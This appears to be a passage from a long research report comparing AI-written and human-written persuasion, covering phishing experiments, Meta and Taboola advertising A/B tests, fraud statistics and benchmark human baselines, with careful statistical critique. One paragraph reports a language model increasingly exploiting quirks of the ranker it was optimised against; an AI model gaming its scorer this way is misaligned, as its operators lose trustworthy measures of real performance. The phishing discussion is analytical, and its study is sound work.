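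Personal details don't always help, however. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that a participant would choose to open the link, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were simulated and only stated what they would do, so the effect may differ in size in a real inbox. The finding does suggest that the benefit of personalisation depends on model quality, since a weak model that garbles a person's details gains less from them.

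Recipients' training can't by itself explain why the AI won in Hoxhunt's tests and lost in Braunschweig. In Hoxhunt's November 2024 results, human emails worked better on experienced users and AI emails worked better on novices. The Braunschweig result fits that pattern, because the staff there had regular training. But by March 2025, Hoxhunt's agent at least matched its red team among experienced users too.

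Training could still matter if it mainly teaches people to recognise familiar templates. Two test emails at Braunschweig in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, while the similar human template in this experiment had 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had become more aware, but say holidays or inactive accounts could also explain the drop. If people learn to spot templates, whichever side personalises more will gain an advantage.

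Model quality and one-sided personalisation are thus the best-supported explanations, but the existing experiments cannot separate them. A better experiment would give several human experts, a weak model and a strong model the same information about the same pool of recipients. It would need about 900 recipients per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% relative AI lead over a human click rate of 24%. At seven minutes per email, the experts would spend more than 100 hours writing. This writing time helps to explain why the human baseline rests on so few emails in both experiments.

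### How "54% against 12%" changed its meaning

Many people know Heiding and colleagues' results only through Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025), which put the click rate for AI-automated phishing emails at 54%, 4.5 times the 12% rate for "standard attempts". The passage describes how phishing changed over the past year and does not mention an experiment. Microsoft also says in the report that it screens 5 billion emails a day, so readers could easily assume that the percentages came from real attacks.

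Both click rates come from the Heiding preprint, which is cited two sentences later, as reference 10, for the claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The 54% is 14 of 26 volunteers, and the 12% is 3 of another 26. The ratio between the two rates has an interval from 1.5 to 14.3. The 50-fold figure comes from an economic model in the same preprint, not from observed criminal earnings. The model had to use a figure from marketing for the share of clicks that lead to a payment.

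"Standard attempts" is also a generous description of what the 12% group received. They all got the same adapted spam email, which advertised a $320 workshop, while the experts' email offered students a chance to work as research assistants. The low click rate may therefore reflect an unattractive offer as much as poor writing.

Later accounts moved further from the experiment. A Microsoft leaflet printed the two percentages beside a figure from the company's own monitoring of 15.9 billion account-creation attempts. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* compared AI with "conventional phishing attempts". PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often than human ones* treated the old spam email as representative of human phishing in general. A Paubox blog post, *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable*,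 said the 12% was for emails "written manually".

The human experts in the experiment also had a click rate of 54%, so they beat the old spam email by as much as the AI did. R was 0.99, but anyone who took 4.5 as the success ratio would conclude that AI had clearly passed human attackers by late 2024.

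## Marketing A/B tests of AI-written and human-written advertisements

An A/B test is a field experiment that a company runs on its own audience. Software randomly assigns each person to version A or B of an email, web page or advertisement, and the company compares how many people respond to each. Many tests include more than two versions.

Advertising produces large and frequent comparisons because a campaign can reach millions of people, most responses come within days, and the platform records them automatically. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers started on Meta's platforms during a twelve-week period in 2025.

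A large test may compare two AI models rather than AI with people. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly gave 34,849 advertisers one of two AI models that suggest new wordings for their ads. The newer model, which Meta had trained on the click rates of past ads, had a 6.7% higher click rate than the older one, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Even with 640,000 ad texts, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.7% to 13%, because click rates vary so much between advertisers. The test had no human arm, so it gives no success ratio R.

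### Meta's test of fifty emails

Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human writing in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. They tested 50 versions of a promotional email at Meta on 5.1 million recipients. People had written ten of the versions as part of normal business, and AI had produced the other 40 by reworking human-written emails.

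To produce the AI versions, a language model wrote five alternatives to a human-written email. A second model, the ranker, ordered the five by predicted performance, using the results of past A/B tests. The language model then used that ranking to write five more, and the ranker chose the best of the ten. The researchers repeated this many times and had people review the winners before any were sent.

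The emails went out in three batches. In the first, each version went to an equal share of recipients. In the later batches, versions that seemed likely to be the best went to larger shares, so that fewer people received weak emails. The outcome was whether the recipient opened the email.

The top six versions were all written by AI, and the best of them had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human version. Two smaller tests of the same system gave similar results. The last two columns of this table contain calculated values, which are explained in the next part.

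| Test | AI versions | Human versions | Sample | Best AI over best human | AI's head start from extra attempts | Chance that AI has the best version if quality is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional email | 40 | 10 | 5.1 million | 45.1% | 0.62 SD | 80% |
| Push notification | 10 | 3 | 2.7 million | 46.7% | 0.69 SD | 77% |
| Second email | 25 | 7 | 2.1 million | 36.2% | 0.61 SD | 78% |

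Chance differences between the groups who received each version can explain very little of the 45.1%. If the three batches were equal in size, each version went to about 34,000 people in the first batch. At an open rate of 20%, chance would typically shift a version's measured rate by only about 1% of its value.

Each AI email began as a human one and people reviewed the results, so the test is closer to a measure of how much AI helps human writers and does not show what AI can do alone. At least nine AI drafts were also discarded for every one sent.

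### How much of the lead could come from extra attempts

The best of 40 emails will usually beat the best of ten, even if the same person wrote them all. Suppose a test compares the best of 40 AI emails with the best of ten human emails, and open rates for both groups follow the same bell curve. The best human email will then be about 1.54 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) above the average and the best AI email about 2.16, so the AI will lead by about 0.62 SD only because it wrote more emails.

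It also means that we learn little from AI having the best version. If quality were equal, AI would have the best email 80% of the time, because it wrote 40 of the 50. It would win all three tests 48% of the time and take all of the top six places 24% of the time.

To convert the head start into a percentage, we need to know how much open rates varied. Lee and colleagues report results relative to the average human email, and we can work out how the best emails did from a simulation in the paper. Their adaptive method lost 0.156 per recipient compared with always sending the best email, which was 66% less than the loss from always sending the best human email. The gap between the best AI email and the best human email is therefore 0.156/0.34, or about 0.46. Since the best AI email was 45.1% above the best human one, the best human email must have been about 1.02 times the human average, and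 the best AI email about 1.48 times.

The share of the 45% that selection can explain depends on the shape of the distribution:

- If the spread of the human emails is typical, selection explains almost nothing. The best human email was only 2% above the average, which suggests an SD of about 1%. A head start of 0.62 SD is then less than one percentage point.
- If we estimate the spread from all 50 emails, selection explains about 13 points. The best of 50 should be 2.25 SD above the average, so a best email at 1.48 suggests an SD of 21%.
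- If most emails do about equally well and a few become hits, selection could explain the whole lead. AI and people might produce hits at the same rate, and the ten human emails might simply have included none.

The results look most like the third case. The emails in places 7 to 22 all fell between the average human email and the best human email, a gap of about 2%, while the winner was far ahead of them. A bell curve would rarely produce that pattern. If AI and humans had equal hit rates, AI would have about a 15% chance of taking the top six places in the first test and first place in both of the others. The three tests favour AI, but they don't rule out equal quality by the usual 5% standard.

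Another way to correct for the AI's extra attempts is to keep the observed open rates but count only ten of its 40 emails, drawn at random. At least one of the ten would beat the best human email in 85% of draws, but only 25% of draws would include the email with the 45.1% lead. With equal numbers of attempts, AI would probably still have won this test, but usually by less.

### A better average, a better best email, or more attempts

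"AI writes better emails than people" can mean that its average email is better, that its best email is better, or that it produces more attempts for the same money. Lee and colleagues' results differ across these three claims.

The typical AI email was no better than the average human one. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the human average, and at least two of those were human, so at most 20 of the 40 AI emails did. Comparing means is slightly more favourable to AI because a few very successful emails raise its average. In the same simulation, the 30 AI emails that the ranker placed highest averaged about 4% above the human mean, which makes R about 1.04. R is about 1.45 if we compare the best of each group instead.

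An advertiser who can test 50 versions on millions of people should care about the best one, but a small business that sends a single AI email without testing it should expect a typical result, which by these figures would be no gain.

Lee and colleagues do not report what either side cost, but a randomised experiment by Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, is relevant to the third claim. They assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report, either with another person or with an AI agent. The teams with AI made 50% more ads per worker. The researchers then ran ads from both kinds of team on X, where the ads appeared about 5 million times, and overall performance was similar.

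The ads from the teams with AI were also more alike, which makes extra drafts less useful. If the quality of any two drafts correlates at ρ, the expected lead of the best draft over the average is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5, the best of 40 drafts is expected to be 1.53 SD above the average, about the same as the best of ten unrelated drafts. A company that generates 40 variations on one idea may therefore do no better than a writer with ten different ideas.

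### Offline scores against live results

The email test also shows how well an offline score predicts what customers do. The ranker scored all 50 emails before any customer saw them. It was trained on the same advertiser's past experiments, so its scores drew on better information than most static benchmarks do.

The email that the ranker placed first finished 43rd of 50, below the average human email. The actual winner was 19th in the ranker's list. Anyone who used the ranker to pick one AI email and compared it with the average human email would have concluded that humans still outperformed AI.

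Lee and colleagues argue that the ranker can still help choose which emails to test, because its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human version. This table compares the ranker's selections with the average result of choosing at random.

| Ranker's choices | Beat the average human email | Expected by chance | Beat the best human email | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
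| Top 10 | 3 | 4.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Top 20 | 10 | 8.8 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Top 30 | 16 | 13.2 | 5 | 3.6 |

A random choice of 30 emails would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the ranker can find winners. However, the ranker had already chosen each AI email from ten drafts, so the really poor drafts were gone and the remaining differences were probably those it was worst at judging.

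The researchers also checked whether repeatedly rewriting text for the ranker actually improved it. They used a second ranker, trained on separate past experiments, as a stand-in for customers. After one round of rewriting, the text gained 0.32 points on the first ranker's scale and 0.36 on the second's. After three rounds, the gain was 0.28 on the first but only 0.16 on the second. The language model was increasingly exploiting quirks of the first ranker, much as developers can raise a benchmark score by training for the benchmark.

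Web pages are also hard to judge without a live test. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash predict the winning page in 330 real A/B tests from screenshots. The model scored 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Among tests with a statistically significant winner it scored 0.11, with an interval that included zero, and a more expensive model did no better.

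Fifteen human experts scored about zero on the same kind of task even though they often agreed with one another, so agreement among experts is poor evidence that they are right. AI may have passed people at this task, but neither is good enough to replace a live test. Dooskin also warns against quoting simple accuracy. The new page usually wins in most catalogues of past tests, so always picking it is right 75 to 85% of the time.

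Offline selection sometimes works. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that chose advertising images offline for Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a live A/B test, its choices did better than random ones. Beating random choices is easier than finding the single best image or beating a professional's choice.

Surveys are another common substitute for live results. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed people an AI ad beside a human one and asked which they preferred. Participants chose the AI ad 51.1% of the time in a study of 400 people and 59.1% of the time in a later study of 800. The researchers describe this as a move from parity to superiority, but the first study tested text tailored to personality, while the second tested ads that had images and used general principles of persuasion. The change in task could explain the difference even if the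 AI had not improved.

Stated preferences can also mispredict engagement. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, surveyed people about AI-written ads and also ran the ads on Meta's platforms. Older adults judging what would appeal to their peers favoured the only style that significantly reduced older adults' engagement in the live test.

### Images from the same advertiser

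Much of the evidence on AI advertising concerns images. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied ads on Taboola, a company that places advertising on news sites. In 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2, and some advertisers ran AI-generated and human-made images in the same campaign.

In the raw figures, AI images had a click rate of 0.76%, against 0.65% for human ones, a ratio (R) of 1.17. If all 370 million views were independent, the interval for R would be 1.163 to 1.169.

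The lead disappeared in a comparison of sibling ads, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same product and campaign. Across 4,633 such ads, R was about 0.93, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.06. The raw lead could have arisen because AI images appeared more often in campaigns that drew many clicks anyway. The very large sample made the raw estimate precise but did not correct for any such difference between campaigns.

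Exner and colleagues then asked five people to rate how artificial each image looked, from 0 for "definitely human-made" to 1 for "definitely AI-generated". Among images rated 0, AI-made ones had about 33% higher odds of a click than human-made ones. This advantage shrank as the rating rose and disappeared at about 0.55. At a rating of 1, AI-made images had about 21% lower odds.

This supports a narrower claim than "AI images beat human images". Nobody randomly assigned how artificial an image looked, so the images that passed as human may also have been better in other ways. An advertiser could still use the finding by discarding AI images that look artificial. Netzer presented the same conclusion from the same 4,633 ads in *AI in Disguise* (February 2026). The image generator dates from 2022, so the result is weak evidence about current AI.

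### Two tests in which AI images won

Daviet and Nishimura tested AI images in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), the AI images had an average click rate of 0.98% and a professional designer's images had 0.65%, so R was 1.51. Images that another AI system made only to look attractive had a rate of 0.78%.

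The winning system had learned from this audience before the contest. Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Online Appendix*, describe nine rounds of live trials, and after each round the system used the click rates to choose new images. This is a legitimate advantage for a product, but it means the test did not compare the skill of an AI and a designer who started with the same information. The test also involved only one designer.

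Eighteen months later the company ran the AI images again without retraining the system. The images had a click rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's new human-designed campaign, so R had fallen to 1.04. The AI's rate was 3.4 times higher than before, but the human rate was five times higher. The second test took place in a busy booking season and used different human ads, so the rise in the human rate could reflect better human work, a more eager audience, or both. An R of 1.51 from one campaign is therefore not a stable measure of how far AI is ahead of people.

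In a 2025 study from New York University and Emory University, ads that AI created from scratch drew "up to 19%" more clicks than ads by human experts, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. Ads that AI only modified did no better than the originals. The researchers think this is because an existing design restricts an image model too much. In the Meta emails, by contrast, all six winners were human text that AI had reworked.

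"Up to" suggests the most favourable of several comparisons, which again raises the problem of selection. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* shows one human-created shampoo ad from the study beside four AI-created ones. If the field test used the same set, the best of the four AI ads would be expected to beat the human ad by about 1 SD even if AI and human ads were equally good on average.

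The result also depended on whether viewers knew how the ad was made. When the researchers labelled the ads as AI-made, their click rate was 31.5% lower than that of unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder. R was therefore about 1.19 without a label and 0.69 with one.

### When each version reaches different people

Many of these comparisons ran on platforms that choose which people see each ad. On Meta, an advertiser can set up an A/B test that makes each user eligible for only one version, chosen at random. Meta's software then decides which of the eligible users see the ad, based partly on who seems likely to respond. If one version appeals to young men and the other to retired women, the software will tend to show each version to the group it appeals to, an effect called divergent delivery.

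Showing the two ads to different audiences can make the AI ad look better when both are equally good. In a hypothetical test, keen shoppers click on either ad 2% of the time and everyone else clicks 0.5% of the time. Keen shoppers make up 60% of the audience the platform picks for the AI ad and 40% of the audience it picks for the human ad. The AI ad gets a click rate of 1.4% and the human ad 1.1%, so R, the ratio of the AI ad's rate to the human ad's, is 1.27.

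Burtch and colleagues measured how common such differences are by comparing the audiences of the two versions on 86 characteristics, including age, sex and a numerical profile that Meta uses to target ads. In the 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful imbalance. They also examined 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare people who are eligible to see a campaign with a random group who are not. Only 0.16% of the differences in those tests were that large.

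Advertisers often give the versions different budgets or target groups on purpose, which accounts for part of the 22%. Among tests with the same settings for both versions, the share was 5.1% when the advertiser only wanted people to see the ad, and 14.4% when it wanted purchases or similar actions, which matter most to a business.

Advertisers can reduce the imbalance by using identical settings, asking Meta to reach as many people as possible, fixing where the ads appear, and showing each person the ad about once. The researchers found no clear imbalance in tests like these, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions. They later found 17 more and ran one themselves. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees and another works there part-time, so they have an interest in defending the tool, but they caution that no settings guarantee balance.

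Another remedy is to randomise places instead of people. For a field test on X, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) divided 2,000 ads among 400 campaigns that covered separate groups of ZIP codes. The platform can still choose whom to reach within each area, but it can't move a campaign to a different part of the country.

The Meta email test largely avoids this problem because no advertising auction decides who receives an email. The Taboola comparison is more vulnerable to it. AI images were shown about 27% less often per day than their human-made counterparts, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Exner and colleagues take this as a sign that the platform treated both kinds alike, but a gap of that size could also reflect divergent delivery. The Instagram and Google tests may also combine the effects of the images and the audiences.

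If Meta's software finds a better audience for the AI ad, the advertiser still gets more clicks, so the difference in audience may not matter to an advertiser who will keep using the same platform. It becomes a problem when someone uses the result as evidence that AI is better at persuading people.

### Clicks and sales

Advertisers want sales, but most of these studies measured clicks or opens, which can be poor predictors of sales. Similarly, most people who clicked in the phishing tests did not give up a password. A misleading subject line can increase opens without increasing sales, and Lee and colleagues did not report purchases.

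Jiang and colleagues say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure well. Suppose 3% of viewers click and 0.1% buy. A test would need about 53,000 viewers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative improvement in clicks, and 1.6 million per arm for the same improvement in purchases. A test can therefore show that AI is ahead on clicks long before it can detect a similar lead in sales.

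Even purchase counts can be misleading. Burtch and colleagues note that Meta's A/B tests count all purchases linked to an ad, including purchases by people who would have bought the product anyway. If the software shows the AI-written ad to a larger number of loyal customers, that ad will seem to sell more. A Lift test avoids this problem by comparing each campaign with a group that did not see it, so a fair comparison of sales from AI-written and human-written ads would need such a group for each ad.

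Exner and colleagues examined purchases for the Taboola ads intended to produce them. The odds that a click led to a purchase were about 18% higher for ads with AI images, but the interval ran from 5% lower to 46% higher.

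## Fraud and crime statistics

Tests of phishing emails and advertisements mostly count clicks, but national fraud statistics count the money that people lost. They also cover whole countries over many years. If losses jump after criminals gain access to AI, it is tempting to conclude that AI deceives people better than human criminals do. Losses, however, are the product of three quantities:

losses = people reached × share deceived × average loss

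The success ratio R compares only the share of people deceived. Suppose criminals send a scam message to 1 million people, 0.1% of them pay, and each victim loses $1,000, for a total of $1 million. The next year the criminals use AI to reach 2 million people and again deceive 0.1%. Losses double to $2 million, but R is 1, so AI has not passed human performance. Losses would also double if AI reached 4 million people and deceived only 0.05% of them, which would make R 0.5.

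Agencies know how many victims complained and how much those victims say they lost. Nobody counts the people who received a scam message and ignored it, so official figures can't show how many people scams reached or what share of them were deceived.

### What moved in the official figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints that people file online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, combines reports from the public with data from nearly 180 sources. One of those sources is IC3, so the two series partly overlap. The totals come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and FTC publications, including *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026).

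| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Losses reported to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9bn | over $6bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | nearly $9bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | over $10bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | $12.8bn |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | $15.9bn |

Losses reported to the FBI rose 33% in 2024, entirely because the average loss per complaint grew by about 36%. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) took the rise as a sign that scammers were getting better at tricking people, but the number of complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000. In 2025, complaints rose 17%, while the average loss rose only 7%.

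A higher average loss could mean that criminals have become more persuasive, that they are choosing richer victims, or that they have moved into more lucrative scams. The FTC attributes most of the rise in its own series to a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more.

The FBI's figures by crime type show where the money went.

| Crime type | Complaints 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Losses 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
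|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | $4,570m | $6,571m | $8,649m |
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | $2,947m | $2,770m | $3,047m |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | $394m | $406m | $798m |
| Phishing and spoofing | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 | $19m | $70m | $216m |

Investment fraud accounts for about half of the total increase since 2023. Government impersonation closely resembles the hypothetical example, because losses almost doubled in 2025 while the average loss rose only 5%. Criminals may have contacted nearly twice as many people or deceived nearly twice the share of those they contacted, and the complaints are consistent with either.

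Of these crimes, business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, most resembles the spear phishing that researchers have tested. Its losses rose by only 3% in two years. Losses in the phishing category rose more than elevenfold while complaints fell by 36%, but this category is a poor guide to phishing as a whole. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so it may count a phishing email that leads to a fake investment as investment fraud.

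UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, collects fraud figures from its members. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%, and cases at 4.06 million, up 11%. Each case is a defrauded card or account, so one person can be counted several times.

The most relevant category is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million, while losses from payments the victim never approved fell 5%, according to Payment Expert (2026). Computer Weekly reports a 7% rise in APP cases, which implies the average loss per case grew by about 11%.

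City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* blames AI for the increase. Yet the same article gives APP losses of £583.2 million for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Losses from fake chief executives, false invoices and impersonation fell to record lows in 2025, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. If AI had made criminals more convincing in general, impersonation losses should have risen too, unless banks' defences against impersonation improved faster.

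The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts phishing websites that its members and the public report. The count barely changed between 2024 (3.76 million) and 2025 (3.8 million), according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026). APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives 1,069,681 for the second quarter of 2026, 10% more than in the previous quarter but 5% fewer than a year earlier. June 2026 had the highest monthly count since April 2023, but was still 29% below that month.

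The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG) counts each phishing site once, however many people it fools, and does not record whether criminals used AI. A single gang can also distort the trend. Attempts to obtain wire transfers through business email compromise rose 88% in the second quarter of 2026, and much of the increase came from one group, Scripted Sparrow.

### Reporting, revisions and countermeasures

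Most fraud victims never complain to an official body. The FTC (2025) cites a study that matched the customer records of nine fraudulent businesses with complaints about them. In cases with average losses below $1,000, 2.0% of victims complained, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses.

The FTC used these rates to estimate the true losses for 2024. People reported $154 million in losses below $1,000 each and $12.6 billion in larger ones. Dividing the first amount by 0.02 and the second by 0.067 gives about $196 billion. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported the loss, the total would be $31.3 billion. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

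A constant reporting rate would leave the trend intact, but a small change in the rate can look like a large rise in fraud. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 5% to 6.2%, reported losses would rise by 24% with no extra fraud, which matches the FTC's whole increase in 2025. The reporting rate does change. Two economists found that a more usable version of the FTC's reporting website substantially increased the number of reports.

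British victims also have a new reason to report fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most APP fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) says victims got back 88% of the money in the first 18 months, up from the 61% UK Finance reported for 2024.

Reports also arrive late. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a fraud from January 2025 first appeared in the annual total 15 months later.

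Even published totals get revised. The FTC's figure for 2024 was $12.5 billion in *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* but was later raised to $12.8 billion. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* gives UK Finance's original 2024 total of £1.17 billion, but the growth rate in the newest report implies about £1.23 billion. That revision, about 5%, is larger than the 4% growth reported for 2025.

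Changes in categories and collection methods create other false trends. In 2025 the FBI added charity fraud as a crime type and reclassified crimes against children from a crime type to a tag. The APWG's count of phishing email campaigns fell from 81,710 to 35,583 in two quarters, then rebounded to 83,951. The APWG says mail systems sometimes stop users from forwarding phishing emails to it, which lowers the count.

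Fraud statistics may not show an improvement in criminals' skill if banks and police stop more of the fraud. UK Finance's figures imply that the value of attempted unauthorised fraud rose by about 6% in 2025, but losses fell because banks blocked 70% of it. In the same report, the fraud detection company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions rose by 62%, while cases of authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose by only 7%. If the two figures covered the same attempts, the share ending in a loss would have fallen by about a third. Criminals could still have deceived more people while banks stopped more of the payments.

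In the US, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. UK Finance includes recovered money in its loss figures, so blocking a payment lowers the British total, but recovering the money afterward doesn't.

### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints in its 2025 report, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The 22,364 complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints, and their $893 million in losses made up 4.3% of all losses.

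The FBI applies the tag to any complaint that mentions AI. The tag can miss most AI use, because someone who receives a fluent email can't tell whether AI wrote it. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise have the tag. The tag can also include scams in which criminals used no AI. A person who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI, and the FTC has pursued several companies for false claims about what their AI products could earn.

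Investment fraud tagged as involving AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion total. The FBI says this gap shows that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if AI had played no part in the other scams.

We also can't use the tag to compare the skill of AI and human criminals. The average loss in investment complaints was about $145,000 with the tag and $117,000 without it, but in romance scams it was about $30,000 with the tag and $40,000 without it. These averages cover only people who complained, and the differences could simply reflect who notices AI. To calculate R, we would also need to know how many people each kind of scam reached.

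### How much real phishing AI writes

Examining the emails avoids relying on victims' guesses. Hoxhunt's customers report suspicious emails that have passed their employers' filters, and Baker and Cartier estimate the share made with AI's help. Their estimate was under 5% for most of 2025. It rose from 4% in November to 56% in December, then fell to 40% in January 2026.

Hoxhunt's analysts looked for signs of AI in the emails and the web pages they linked to. Language models often produce neatly structured code with descriptive comments, such as "Main Content", which recipients can't see. Other signs were emojis beside the requested action, rounded buttons, highlighted boxes with a thick left border, and polished, formal language. None of these is proof, since a careful person can also write formally. The method can miss AI-written text that a criminal pastes into an old template with none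 of the other signs, and it misses AI used to research victims or write malware.

The measured share therefore depends on the detector:

measured share = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of emails written by AI, c is the share of those that the method catches, and f is the share of human-written emails that it wrongly flags. The 4% in November could mean that AI wrote none of the emails and the method wrongly flagged 4% of them. It could also mean that AI wrote 40% of the emails and the method caught a tenth of those.

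False positives are a less likely explanation for the December figure. As long as the method flags AI emails at least as often as human ones, f was at most 4% in November. If f stayed the same, at least 54% of the December emails were AI-made. The series is therefore better evidence that AI use was common in December than that it was rare in November. Sampling adds further doubt, because November's sample was smaller than the other two and Baker and Cartier do not give the sizes. A few large campaigns built on one template could also change the share substantially.

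Filters can also distort estimates of how much phishing AI writes. Suppose AI writes 20% of the phishing emails that criminals send, and its emails get past filters four times as often as human ones. AI emails would then make up half of the phishing in inboxes. If employees recognise and report AI emails less often than human ones, their reports would understate AI's share of the phishing in inboxes.

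Other companies publish much higher figures. The security company Kaseya says that 83% of phishing emails use AI, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. Kaseya took the figure from unnamed "industry research". The figure covers emails that use AI content "in some way", which could include a human-written email whose grammar a chatbot corrected.

Differences in detection alone are unlikely to explain the gap. If 83% of the emails in Hoxhunt's samples had been AI-made in both months, and the method never flagged human ones, it would have caught about 5% of the AI-made emails in November and 67% a month later. More plausibly, the two companies were counting different things.

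Hoxhunt describes the December jump as a 14-fold surge in AI-generated attacks, but the figure compares AI's share of phishing emails before and after the jump. The number of AI emails rose 14-fold only if the total stayed constant. If criminals had kept sending as many human-made emails as before, AI emails would have increased about 30-fold and total phishing would have more than doubled. The APWG counted only 3% more phishing sites in December than in November, and slightly fewer email campaigns. Its data cover a different population, but they suggest that criminals mostly replaced old templates with AI-made ones.

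### The delay before criminals adopted AI

Hoxhunt's agent beat its human red team in March 2025, nine months before the surge in real AI phishing. The December emails were mass mailings with better grammar and graphics, not copies of what the agent had done, so the delay is better counted from when ChatGPT could first write a usable phishing email. It could do so by Hoxhunt's first test in March 2023, 33 months before the surge.

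The delay had not ended by January 2026 for the agent's ability to tailor emails to each recipient. Baker and Cartier were still waiting for AI agents to carry out spear phishing on a large scale. Many criminals' attempts at automatic personalisation left placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" in the text, and these errors did not become less common during 2025.

Criminals had little reason to adopt AI quickly, because cheap phishing kits full of obvious mistakes dominated until the end of 2025. A criminal who uses such a kit will switch when AI earns more for the same money and effort, even if a professional red team could still write better emails. The AI might have outperformed that criminal years earlier, or it might deceive no more people and only save time. The date of mass adoption is therefore poor evidence of when AI passed human performance.

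### Limits on how large the effect can be

Fraud statistics are still the best available measure of harm, which matters to a bank or government whether or not AI is more persuasive than people. They can also test claims about AI's effect. If AI takes over a share q of criminals' attempts and everything else stays the same, losses change by a factor of

1 + q(R − 1)

If R is 1.24, as in Hoxhunt's March 2025 test, an AI share of 5% would raise losses by about 1%, and the 40% share measured in January 2026 would raise them by about 10%. Losses from business email compromise fell by 6% in 2024 and rose by 10% in 2025, so even the larger effect of a real crossing would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the national figures.

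However, very large effects should be visible. ITPro's article on Kaseya reports that 40% of business email compromise attacks use generative AI, and that AI phishing has a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for standard emails. The click rates match Microsoft's, which came from an experiment on 101 volunteers. If AI were 4.5 times as effective in 40% of attacks, losses would be 2.4 times as high as without it. The FBI's figures show that losses rose 3% between 2023 and 2025. Assuming criminals used little AI in 2023, both claims can hold only if other factors cut losses by more than half in two years.

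Official totals can also expose simple mistakes. The same article says annual phishing losses rose from $18.7 billion to $70 billion. The FBI's tables give $18.7 million for 2023 and $70.0 million for 2024, so the article's figures are a thousand times too high. A loss of $70 billion would have been more than four times the total losses reported to the FBI for all internet crime in 2024.

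## Benchmarks with a human score

National fraud totals measure real harm, but they don't show the success rate of either the AI or humans. A benchmark that people have also taken gives both rates, which are enough to calculate the success ratio R. How meaningful R is depends on how the test makers obtained the human score.

### How a benchmark gets a human baseline

Test makers start by choosing questions. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43% included new handwritten items, 43% reused items from older benchmarks, and 31% included items that a language model had written.

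This choice can favour one side. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built the test of simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* from 315 questions that at least one of five AI models had answered wrongly. Four people tried each question, and 80.3% of their answers were right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with others that failed a quality check. This raised the human score to 90.8% on the remaining 136 questions, without anyone answering them again.

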